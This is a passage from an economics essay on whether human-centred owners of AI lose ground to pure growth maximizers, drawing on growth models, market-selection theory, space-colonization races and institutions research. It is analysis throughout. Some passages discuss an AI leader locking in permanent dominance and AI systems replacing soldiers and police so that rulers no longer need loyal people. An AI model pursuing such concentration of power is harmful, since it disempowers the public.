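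Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general test for which kind of growth applies. They ask by what percentage the rate of new improvements rises when the stock of technology rises by 1%, counting every feedback loop. Below 1%, growth fades. At exactly 1% it is exponential, and above 1% it accelerates without any increase in outside inputs. The test also applies to any other resource that helps produce more of itself, and it sorts losses between two otherwise equal owners as follows.

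| Response to a 1% larger stock | A single loss | A constant loss of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Fades away | Settles at a fixed factor |
| Exactly 1% | Stays at a fixed factor | Keeps widening |
| Above 1% | Keeps widening | Widens faster still |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in AI research would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do, made that research at least 15% more productive. They put the increase since coding agents arrived at roughly 9% per point. They add that this figure has been rising lately and that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The estimate doesn't cover an owner's factories and power stations, which may respond quite differently.

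Even a real acceleration would end. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and data for training as possible limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth speeds up only until the cycle of AI improving AI runs at machine speed, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it reaches a ceiling. The gap from a one-time loss would widen while growth accelerates and hold steady while growth is exponential. At the ceiling, laggards could catch up in technology. Davidson points out that this may come too late, because a leader could use its temporary advantage to claim most of the solar system's energy and make its lead permanent.

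### Trade and shared ownership

The calculations so far treat each owner as a separate economy, but real owners trade. Two owners who trade extensively grow as one economy, so neither grows faster because of its size. Davidson gives the example of the United States, which produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading with the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He notes that the United States and its allies are already above half.

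Breaking off trade would sharply reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. But if everyone's output fell to a third, each country's share of the total would stay the same, and a growth maximizer with a 60% share might accept a few bad months in return for permanent dominance. A human-centered owner in the same position might refuse to make everyone poorer, and so give up that chance of dominance because of its values. Davidson expects that many Americans would find breaking off trade for this purpose unappealing, while a small group that had seized power in a coup might not.

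Ruthless owners also risk being shut out by each other. If 51 of 100 equal owners can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join the first bloc has reason to worry about the second. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, which suggests that an alliance of growth maximizers, who share only a wish to grow, would be more fragile than one with a common ideology.

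Capital markets can close gaps more directly, because an owner that can buy shares in any company can earn the same return as everyone else, even if it would have run those companies less profitably itself. According to Trammell, inequality in a fully automated economy would stabilize if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The productivity loss from an owner's values would then not affect its relative wealth. Buying shares works well for an owner that only wants its own plants to be safe, but less well if it also refuses to profit from other people's unsafe plants.

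Trammell doubts that returns will be equal. Some of the fastest-growing firms are open only to founders, early employees and large private investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that the heirs of old fortunes might have kept pace with the economy if they could have bought a share of all of it. That was very hard before index funds existed, he said, and may be getting hard again. Imas thought that freely available models six to nine months behind the best ones could spread the gains much as electricity did, so that owning ordinary companies would be enough. Even a small difference in returns can matter. An owner that reinvests everything and earns 9.5% while its rivals earn 10% grows 5% more slowly than they do, the same cut in growth as in the first table.

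### Whether copying can keep up

An owner that falls behind in technology can copy the leader, which is usually easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly for this reason. Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to his own argument. OpenAI made systems similar to its o1 model easier to build just by announcing it. Rivals can train on the answers of any model whose developer sells access to it, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. A leader that wanted to prevent all this would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales.

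If a follower copies the leader's technology with a constant lag, it stays a fixed percentage behind instead of falling further behind. With a lag of *L* years, and the leader's productivity doubling every *T* years, the follower's productivity is 2^(−*L*/*T*) of the leader's. A lag of 10 years and a doubling time of 30 keep the follower about 21% behind. But it doesn't get back the capital or land it has already lost. Trammell expects catch-up to slow or end after full automation, because poor countries have caught up mainly by giving new equipment to workers who were producing far less than they could, and that source of growth will be gone.

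Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that copying may be far too slow. People take months or years to buy a new product, take it apart and build their own version. People in other countries won't do this work 100 times faster just because the leader's economy runs 100 times faster than today's. In the formula, *T* then falls from 30 years to about four months while *L* stays at 10 years, which leaves the follower with less than a billionth of the leader's productivity. Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to decline once AI systems in data centers do the sensitive work and few people know the secrets.

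Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should do about the same for copying, which has more clues to start from. *L* then falls to about five weeks and the follower is again 21% behind. Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superhuman AI that nobody else would have for months, while Davidson was imagining followers with AI almost as good as the leader's. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during very rapid AI progress could leave a country like Germany unable to copy in time. He thought it might still catch up later if AI progress slowed while the build-up of factories and robots had years to run. Kokotajlo expected the rapid AI progress and the build-up to overlap, so that by the time AI progress slowed, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful capital.

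Human-centered owners with equally good AI start in the situation Davidson had in mind, and copying should limit how far their values set them back in technology. They could still gradually end up in the other situation. An owner that grows more slowly can afford less computing power, and if its AI falls far enough behind as a result, the owner can no longer copy quickly.

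## Spending on people now or later

An owner with consumption values can practice *deferral*, which means competing at full strength now and spending on what it values later. If deferral always worked, an owner that wanted to build hospitals would lose almost no influence by wanting to. But deferral works only if the contest ends with something left to spend, the owner still wants hospitals by then, and the patients can wait.

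### Selection for patience

Christiano argued in 2013 that many people are wrong to expect long competition to strip away kindness and leave only self-interest. He reasoned that anyone who cares about the distant future should gather resources first, whatever they want them for. This resembles the strategy-stealing assumption he set out later.

Christiano thought that competition instead removes impatience. Investors who spend less today end up with more of the wealth. People who care what government looks like in 100 years use their political influence on that, while others use theirs to win this year's disputes. He expected that over a thousand years, preferences about one's own life would lose out to preferences about what society is like in the long run.

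History doesn't look much like this, and he gave two reasons. Animals don't plan backward from distant goals, so evolution could only give them short-sighted drives that happen to make them multiply. Humans plan better, but they can't copy their values into their children, and a foundation that grows by hiring drifts toward the values of the people it hires. Machines could both plan for distant goals and copy their values into new machines.

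Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks the argument into three premises and disputes each of them:

1. People who care most about the long-run future will have more than their share of influence over it.
2. Their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's own, by his own standards. (Christiano guessed at a factor of 10, probably not 1,000.)
3. If such people shape the future, it will be good.

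Crawford's most important objection here is to the second premise. He argues that patience is no sign of goodwill, since Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have also cared strongly about the distant future. He illustrates this with the replicator equation, in which a group's share *x* of the population changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is the group's own growth rate and *f̄* is the average. If patient, benevolent people start at 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is short-sighted and grows at a rate of 1, the benevolent group reaches 60% in ten years. If there are also fanatics, who start at 0.2% and grow at a rate of 1.8, the benevolent group peaks at about 20%, when fanatics already make up half the population, and then declines.

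Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing quickly, and the benevolent group outgrows them all because it grows steadily. But a growth maximizer never stops to spend, so its advantage over owners who do spend is permanent. A human-centered owner can match its growth by delaying its own spending, but can't exceed it.

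Crawford responds to the first premise by pointing out that people who take the long run seriously are often hesitant, because they are more aware that a drastic step could go wrong and that they might later reject the values behind it. A short-sighted politician doesn't have these worries and can still change the next century by accident. Crawford's objection to the third premise is that well-meaning people could fail to align their AI, or succeed and then regret the values they gave it. Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about the future, not that it will be bad.

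I think it is still true, more narrowly, that owners who spend early lose ground to competitors whatever the money buys. An owner that spends on yachts falls behind just as fast as one that spends the same amount on hospitals.

### What markets select for

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) contains a formal counterpart to Christiano's argument. It analyzes which consumers survive in an economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. A consumer "vanishes" if its consumption falls toward zero in the long run. Whether this happens depends entirely on the consumer's beliefs and its discount factor, the weight it gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's.

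Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index,

*s* = log β − *I*,

where β is the discount factor and *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. (*I* is the relative entropy, which is zero for perfect beliefs.) Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes. Attitudes to risk drop out. The model has a single consumption good, so it makes no distinction between generous and selfish spending.

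Suppose two owners have the same beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.97 and the other 0.96. The arithmetic is simplest with logarithmic utility, where doubling spending always adds the same satisfaction.

1. Such an owner spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year, so the first spends 3% and the second 4%.
2. Both make the same investments and earn the same return, so only their spending changes their relative wealth.
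3. Each year the second owner's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by 0.96/0.97, or about 0.990.
4. It halves after log 2 / log(0.97/0.96) years, which is about 67.

If the two owners start with equal wealth, the less patient one has a third of their combined wealth after 67 years, 11% after 200 and 0.6% after 500. Even the more patient owner's wealth halves every 23 years relative to that of a growth maximizer that spends nothing and earns the same return.

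Poor forecasting does similar damage. A trader who believes that a fair coin lands heads 57% of the time falls behind about as fast as the owner with the lower discount factor. A human-centered owner with better forecasts could therefore spend more than its rivals without falling behind. But if everyone has equally good AI, their beliefs should be much the same, and the outcome then depends on patience.

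The result fails in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley explain that overly optimistic traders can push an asset's price so high that sensible traders prefer to spend now and save less. This is the right choice given the price, but the sensible traders may still vanish. In an example they cite from other economists, the only assets are money and one risky asset, and a patient trader with correct beliefs is ruined. Markets for AI companies may be incomplete in a similar way, since Trammell found that some of the fastest-growing firms are closed to most investors.

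The result can also fail when the economy grows without limit, because tastes then matter again. Suppose satisfaction from consumption *c* is *c*^δ/δ, where a lower δ means that extra spending loses its appeal faster. If total resources grow at a rate *g*, the survival index becomes log β − *I* + δ*g*. In the example above, the more patient owner's index is higher by about 0.01 without growth. The less patient owner can overtake the other if its δ is higher by just over 0.1 when growth is 10% a year, or by about 0.5 when growth is 2%.

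This happens because an owner whose wants are soon satisfied expects to be rich later and so sees less reason to save now. An owner who wants a comfortable life for a given number of people is easy to satisfy, and so has less reason to save than one who wants as many happy lives as possible.

Growth alone doesn't overturn the result. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) compared traders with identical tastes and different beliefs, and found that accurate forecasters still win in a growing economy if relative risk aversion (roughly, how strongly people dislike betting a given percentage of what they have) stays below some limit. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) add another exception, in which the most patient traders are also poor forecasters and may drive out better-informed ones.

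### Saving the galaxies for last

Space is the extreme case for deferral, because the contest could last for billions of years. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models a wave of colonization in which "seeds" travel to stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds toward more distant stars. Hanson argues that if nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the front, and those who linger to enjoy a star will fall behind. He later wrote that the mix of personalities in such a future depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008).

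Carl Shulman replied in 2012 with a story about two civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race at nearly full speed to the most distant reachable galaxies and only then start creating welfare.

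The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions reflecting their values, but these would add very little weight. Any probe needs an AI, navigation data and a vast library of technology. Instructions to create happy lives on arrival, or to obey later orders from home, might add a billionth to the data. Engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the data, so the delay might be one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts. That is less than four days at close to the speed of light. Random events such as meteorite strikes would matter more.

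Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, and the disadvantage from this delay stops mattering once they have all been claimed. If space were endless, even this delay would let the Locusts eventually surround their rivals and take almost everything beyond them. Shulman also expected digital error correction to keep the instructions intact.

Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could end up with a large share if they competed as aggressively as everyone else and used their stars only after falling too far behind the frontier to affect it. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

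### When speed has to be bought

Carlsmith's locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, which makes them harder to match. A rival that wants to use galaxies for anything else can keep up only by burning them too, which leaves it with nothing to use. Putting off spending on people then fails, because the owner has to use up the resources it was saving.

Shulman had considered such burning and thought the Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, wherever the extra speed gained them more than it used up. They would stop as space filled and speed lost its value, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

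How much this leaves them depends on how far each probe travels before it stops to build more. Suppose galaxies are spread evenly through a sphere and colonists must burn every galaxy they launch from, so only those reached on the last hop survive. If each hop covers half the distance to the edge, 88% of the galaxies survive. With hops of a tenth of the distance, 27% do, and with hops of a hundredth, only 3%. Hanson's model has many short hops, as the later paper *Space races* points out, while long-range colonization takes few generations and limited resources, so competitive pressure has less room to build up. Greenblatt suspects that a small fraction of a galaxy would be enough to reach nearly the maximum speed. If so, that also favors the Eudaimonians, since no one would need to burn whole galaxies.

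A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the separate problem that a race to launch probes could disadvantage anyone who wants to reflect first. Ten years of deliberation would put a civilization ten light-years behind, a thousand times the delay from Shulman's payload. Reflection can also be partly deferred, because probes could leave at once and wait for instructions. But the owner would still have to launch them before knowing what it wanted them to do, and trust them to obey billions of light-years away.

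The survivors would also have to defend what they had claimed. If attack is easier than defense, an owner that stops to build homes can lose them to a neighbor that never stopped building weapons. The owner may also have frail humans to protect, which Carlsmith lists as a possible weakness of good values. He is skeptical of confident claims that defense has the advantage in space. The same commenter put the chance that it does at perhaps 80%, and concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Although this is one person's guess about a kind of war that has never happened, it suggests that the danger may be limited but still significant.

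In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three conditions that could each let people ignore competitive pressure: world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong defensive advantage. He compares the last to the position of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the continents but for a long time couldn't reach the islands. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from each other. Assadi considers it unclear whether defense will have the advantage before then.

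### People who need support now

An owner that wants to help people alive today can't put off its spending until the last galaxy is reached, or even until an economic race on Earth ends. If it waits 50 years, many of today's adults will be dead before it starts. It can still do good then, but for other people. Christiano expected selection to weaken this kind of concern for people alive today, because it is about what happens to particular people soon.

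How much influence an owner loses by supporting people depends on whether it spends a fixed sum or a fixed percentage of its wealth each year. Suppose a human-centered owner has $200 billion and supports a million people at $10,000 a year each, for a total of $10 billion a year, or 5% of its initial wealth. A growth maximizer also starts with $200 billion but supports nobody. Both earn 10% a year, compounding continuously. The table compares spending a fixed $10 billion a year, in constant prices, with giving away 5% of wealth every year.

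| Year | Fixed bill: wealth relative to rival | Fixed bill: share of owner's wealth | Fixed 5%: wealth relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 68% | 2.7% | 61% |
| 20 | 57% | 1.2% | 37% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.07% | 8% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.0005% | 0.7% |

An owner with $200 billion and a fixed bill of $10 billion a year in effect sets aside half of its fortune, since $100 billion at a 10% return pays the bill forever. The other half grows as fast as its rival's fortune. A fixed bill therefore reduces the owner's wealth but not its long-run growth rate, while spending a fixed percentage of wealth each year lowers the growth rate permanently.

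The faster the owner's wealth grows, the less it needs to set aside to cover the fixed bill. At a return of 20%, it needs to set aside only $50 billion, so it eventually has a quarter less wealth than it would have had without the bill. At 5% it needs the full $200 billion and never grows, and below 5% it eventually runs out of money. Supporting people is therefore most dangerous for an owner that starts small or grows slowly, even if the same bill would be trivial for it a few decades later. AI could also lower the bill by making food, housing and medicine cheaper.

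But bills tend to rise. With a return of 10%, a bill that rises by 2% a year requires the owner to set aside $125 billion instead of $100 billion. If the bill rises by 5% a year, it takes the whole $200 billion, and the owner falls behind just as if it gave away 5% of its wealth. There are at least two reasons to expect a rise. People may want their living standards to keep up with the economy, and an owner that cares about equality would want this too. The population may also grow. Assadi notes that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back to subsistence. Promising $10,000 a year to everyone alive could therefore cost far less than promising it to all their descendants.

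An owner could also give people capital once. In the example, $100,000 for each of the million people would earn each of them $10,000 a year at a 10% return. This takes the same $100 billion from the owner, but the people would own the capital, so they wouldn't depend on the owner's continued goodwill.

### Keeping the same values while waiting

If owners put off spending on people for long, their goodwill may not last. Assadi discusses *value erosion*, a term from the political scientist Allan Dafoe for the risk that competition permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be. Competition can do this by changing what the competitors want. Even if they can later stop competing and choose freely, they will choose according to the changed values.

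The rise of agriculture shows that competition can lead people to outcomes far from what they would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, according to Assadi, but farming fed more people per acre, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Probably few of them would have chosen this outcome, but no one could prevent it.

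An owner that defers spending on people risks coming to treat growth as the aim rather than a means. Carlsmith expects steady pressure in this direction, because owners that value power for its own sake may have an edge over those that want it for something else. Owners that don't mind their values changing also don't have to spend resources preventing it. A firm that plans to grow for 50 years and then endow hospitals will hire and promote people who are good at growth, and those people will eventually decide when to start endowing hospitals. They can always justify waiting longer, since a larger firm could endow more of them.

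Small risks add up over time. If each change of leadership has a 5% chance of ending the original purpose, and leaders change every 25 years, the purpose has only a 36% chance of surviving for 500 years. This gives an owner a reason to spend some of its money early, even though doing so reduces its future influence.

AI could reduce the risk. Assadi points out that AI systems needn't age or die, can store complicated values with error correction, and might be reset if their goals drift. But keeping an AI's goals stable doesn't guarantee that its owners' values will stay the same. If the founder's heirs no longer care about hospitals, obedient AI will help them grow instead.

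The founder could instead order the AI to follow the original plan regardless of what the heirs want. This protects the hospitals from greedy heirs, but it also prevents wiser heirs from correcting the founder's mistakes, and Crawford warns that people may lock in values they would not endorse on reflection. The choice is easier when the plan is simple and can be completed soon, like feeding people who are already alive, than when it concerns what to do with a galaxy in a few billion years.

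## Obeying law and respecting other people's rights

An owner can't postpone obeying a rule against theft the way it can postpone spending on hospitals. So if theft, fraud and coercion make owners grow faster, an owner that refuses to use them falls behind from the start. Countries where people have secure rights are on average far richer than countries where they don't, which seems to suggest that respecting rights helps growth. But the benefit to a country may not reach an owner that respects rights, and it may depend on human workers whom AI will replace.

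### Extractive and inclusive institutions

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for research on how institutions, the rules of political and economic life, affect prosperity. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Johnson (2025) defines *inclusive institutions* as strong economic and political rights for the vast majority of people. *Extractive institutions* concentrate power and opportunity in a few hands, which usually enriches a local elite and leaves everyone else far behind. In the extreme case, the Belgian Congo, the colonial state gave private property little protection and existed mainly to transfer resources to the colonizer.

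Inclusion should raise growth partly because secure property makes investment worthwhile. Suppose a workshop costs $100,000 to build and would bring in $130,000. If officials have a 25% chance of seizing it before it earns anything, it brings in only $97,500 on average, and a sensible investor won't build it. Inclusive institutions also let newcomers with better methods challenge established firms, whereas a powerful elite would block them. And people who keep what they earn have a reason to work well without guards watching them.

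Johnson contrasts the United States with India under British rule. American law protected people who wanted to build businesses, immigrants arrived in record numbers, and by the 1890s the country was the world's largest industrial power. India had been a major producer of textiles and metal goods. The British ran its railways for their own trade and to move troops against unrest, and India became an exporter of raw cotton and opium.

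Some rights matter more for growth than others. *Unbundling Institutions* separates protection against expropriation from the rules for enforcing private contracts, and finds that contract rules appear to affect only the form of finance. People can often work around weak contract rules by changing the terms of a deal, such as by asking for collateral, but they have fewer defenses against someone who can seize their property. Changing the terms also limits what an owner of AI can gain by breaking contracts, since partners who expect a breach will demand payment in advance.

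### The settler mortality study

Rich countries may be able to afford better institutions, so the correlation between rights and income doesn't show which causes which. To separate the two, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, used the death rates of Europeans in the colonies, most of them soldiers, on the assumption that these rates had shaped early institutions but had no other effect on incomes today. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and demanded the rights they had at home. Colonial powers tended to set up states designed to extract wealth in places where malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans. Much of this pattern outlasted independence.

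The study covers 64 former colonies, each scored from 0 to 10 for protection against expropriation. In a direct comparison, one extra point goes with about 68% more income per person. The economists then predicted each country's score from its colonial death rate alone, so that the predictions couldn't reflect how rich the country later became. Comparing incomes with these predicted scores, they estimated that an extra point makes a country about 2.6 times as rich (the coefficient on the logarithm of income is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16). If that is right, institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income up to sevenfold.

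The method would fail if the diseases themselves were keeping these countries poor. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because most adults who grew up with malaria and yellow fever had some immunity. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 11 to 13 per 1,000 a year, compared with 70 to 170 for British troops there.

In a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) challenged the death rates instead. Only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders. Hong Kong's comes from a British force campaigning 1,200 miles away, near Beijing. For 16 Latin American countries, Acemoglu and his co-authors multiplied the death rates of Catholic bishops by 4.25 to match those of soldiers. Soldiers on campaign also die of disease more often than soldiers in barracks, and campaign rates are more common in the data for countries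 with poor property protection, which favors the hypothesis. When Albouy allowed for the difference between campaign and barracks rates and dropped the rates borrowed from other countries, the link between mortality and property protection virtually disappeared.

In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson agreed that some of the highest death rates could mislead. They capped all rates at 250 per 1,000, which strengthened their results. They objected that Albouy had dropped almost 60% of the countries, and reported that with the cap their findings hold even for the 28 that remain. Johnson has since repeated the analysis with capped rates and incomes from 2023. He estimates that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of institutions raises yearly income per person by $7,840. Leaving out Africa cuts the estimated effect by about a third,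 though it stays well above zero. Using newer incomes doesn't correct the old death rates, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Education, dictators and democracy

Settlers brought their education as well as their laws. In 2004 Edward Glaeser and three co-authors argued that growth and education improve institutions more than the reverse. According to NBER's *Democracy, Dictators, and Growth*, they credit East Asia's postwar success to dictators who chose good policies, not to institutions that constrained them. Johnson doubts that education explains the colonial pattern, given which Europeans went where. Colonial administrators were highly educated, and merchants could at least read and count. The education argument still has some force, because the few thousand British officials who governed more than 300 million Indians can't have raised the average level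 of schooling much.

Korea fits both accounts. North and South Korea had similar incomes in 1945. South Korea's income per person is now about 45 times what it was in 1946, while North Korea's hasn't risen in decades. Johnson attributes the difference to institutions. But South Korea has been a robust democracy only since the 1980s, after two decades of fast growth under authoritarian governments that let private firms prosper. Secure business property may therefore matter for growth well before political rights do.

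Political rights do seem to help economic growth eventually. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tracked countries before and after they became democratic, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for earlier economic trends. They estimate that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run, or over roughly 30 years according to their summary in ProMarket (2018). Their results suggest that democracies invest more, educate more people, provide better public services and suffer less unrest.

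A 20% gain spread over 30 years adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth each year. After those 30 years the gap stops widening, so staying undemocratic lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

### Forced labor in Peru and Java

The *mita*, a system of forced mining labor in Peru and Bolivia, mainly violated one right, whereas comparisons between countries mix many rights together. From 1573 to 1812, it required certain districts to send a seventh of their working-age men to the mines every year. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares places on either side of the system's boundary, where people would probably have fared alike without it. Two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consume about 25% less than those outside, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common. Dell traces the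 damage through land ownership and public services, as mita districts historically had fewer large landowners and less education.

Sugar in Java had a different legacy. In the 19th century the Dutch colonial government set up sugar factories there and forced nearby villages to grow cane. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, found that people near the old factories are now richer and better educated than people near similar sites where the Dutch could have built factories but didn't. These areas also have more industry and infrastructure. Even the villages that had to grow cane have more schools than villages just outside each factory's catchment area.

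A likely reason for the contrast is that Peru's miners left home to work, while Java's factories brought industry to the villages. The Java study compares some parts of a Dutch colony with others. It can't show how the island would have developed with the same factories and free labor, so it doesn't show that forced labor is better for development.

### Fast growth with weak rights

From the late 1920s the Soviet Union seized farmland and ran labor camps, yet it industrialized within a few decades, largely by moving peasants into factories. Growth faded in the 1970s, and the state collapsed in 1991. China has been one of the fastest-growing large economies since 1978, also under one-party rule. The columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Acemoglu and his co-authors quote in ProMarket, argued that a "reasonably enlightened" single party can impose difficult but necessary policies. But China's reforms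 also let farmers sell part of their crops for profit and let private firms operate, so people's rights were weak but improving when growth took off.

Johnson accepts that countries with extractive institutions can grow strongly for decades before a shock derails them. They can use technologies developed mostly in more inclusive places. The prospect of such a shock is little comfort to a human-centered owner, because a contest over AI could end before one arrives.

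### When one owner breaks the rules

These studies measure how places fare, not whether stealing would help an owner gain on others. A whole society can lose from theft even while the thief becomes more powerful. Dell measured the harm to districts that supplied the miners, but not how much Spain gained from the silver.

Suppose 100 owners have 100 units each and all grow by 5% a year. One of them seizes a single unit from each of the others, which gives it 199 units and raises its share of influence from 1% to almost 2%. The victims then invest more cautiously, and growth falls to 4% for everyone, including the thief. The thief keeps its larger share because the slowdown affects everyone equally. For about 72 years, it is also richer than it would have been without the theft.

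Honest owners who refuse to carry out one such theft forgo a one-time gain in their share of wealth (a level effect). Repeated theft would put them further behind. If the thief could take 1% of everyone else's wealth each year, its share of total wealth would pass 10% after ten years and reach half after 68. The other 99 owners would probably stop it long before then, but only if they acted together.

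A growth maximizer can also respect some people's rights and ignore others'. Colonial governments in North America wanted more European settlers, so they offered them reasonable contract law, stable courts and religious freedom, while taking land from Indigenous people. Settlers got rights largely because they could have stayed at home. An owner that respects everyone's rights gives up only what such a rival takes from people it doesn't need, which may be very little when growth depends on nearly everyone.

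An owner can obey the law without respecting other people's rights. The mita was legal, so a law-abiding mine owner could use forced labor. English wool producers facing competition from better Indian cloth successfully lobbied to restrict imports. A powerful growth maximizer often doesn't need to break the law because it can get the law changed. Promising to obey the law therefore slows such an owner's growth only a little, but also refusing to profit from unjust laws can slow it much more.

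### When AI replaces workers

People's willing effort is the source of growth that AI threatens most directly. Suppose a ruler takes a fraction *t* of everything a territory produces. Machines produce *M* regardless of *t*, while people produce *P*(1 − *t*) because they work less when they keep less. The ruler's income is *t*[*M* + *P*(1 − *t*)], which is highest when *t* = (*M* + *P*)/(2*P*), or at 100% once *M* exceeds *P*. The table compares this ruler with one that never takes more than half.

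| People's share of potential output | Most profitable take | Income lost by taking only half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 63% | 4% |
| 60% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 44% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

When people do all the work, even a greedy ruler leaves them half of what they produce. When they account for half of potential output or less, the ruler does best by taking everything, even though people then stop working. A more restrained ruler who follows the same rule throughout gives up nothing at first but a great deal later. The calculation leaves out revolts and the investment that new machines require, both of which would favor restraint.

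Several recent works make similar predictions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse" argument, which holds that all industries could come to resemble resource extraction because owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) argues that the social contract loses its basis if AI that serves as both labor and capital replaces people in most kinds of work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that states funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent their citizens.

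How far people's share of output falls depends partly on policy. According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), Acemoglu thinks that AI development has focused too much on replacing workers and too little on helping them do more. Institutions also influence which kind of AI firms build and deploy, according to the paper. Inclusive institutions might therefore preserve some of the conditions that make such institutions profitable, at least while AI that works with people remains competitive with AI that replaces them.

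The benefit of inclusion has changed with technology before. Johnson reports that many colonies that were relatively urban and wealthy before European rule ended up relatively poor after the Industrial Revolution. Countries with inclusive institutions adopted the new machines faster. Industrial growth needed large numbers of people to start firms, learn trades and move to new work. Inclusion may not help growth in the same way if growth needs mostly chips and electricity.

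### What oil states suggest

Oil-rich states offer a rough preview, because their governments can fund themselves with income that requires few workers. The *resource curse* hypothesis is that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family rich from the 1990s on, while much of the population stayed poor. Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and saved much of the revenue in a public fund. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous services but little political power, and rely on migrant workers who have far fewer rights than citizens.

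These cases suggest that when a government doesn't need its people's work, how it treats them depends heavily on who held power before the money arrived and what those in power wanted. Norway remains one of the richest countries in the world, so the cases don't show that decent governments fall behind. But Norway has never had to compete with Equatorial Guinea for survival, so its example is little evidence of what would happen in a contest where one side could take over the other.

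A ruler's need for investment can protect investors without protecting anyone else. Even governments that neglect their citizens usually protect oil companies whose equipment and skills they need. Venezuela was an exception. In 2007 it took over projects run by ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, and both companies left. Its oil output later collapsed, although mismanagement, low prices and American sanctions also contributed.

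AI could make the resemblance closer than oil has. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Johnson notes that railways made it cheaper for the British to hold India. AI systems that do the work of police and soldiers would reduce a ruler's need for loyal people much further.

### Why raiding other owners may not pay

Owners of AI will probably still need other owners' investment after they stop needing workers. AI runs on chips, data centers and power stations, and owners build fewer of these where someone might seize them. Seized chips also lose value quickly. If they lose 30% a year, the estimate Trammell cites, they are worth about a third of their original value after three years. Whoever seized them would then need a steady supply of new ones, which the victims would have good reason to build out of reach. While owners depend on one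 another's factories, respecting property should put them at little competitive disadvantage. This incentive to respect property weakens if one owner controls the whole supply chain, from the mines to the chip factories.

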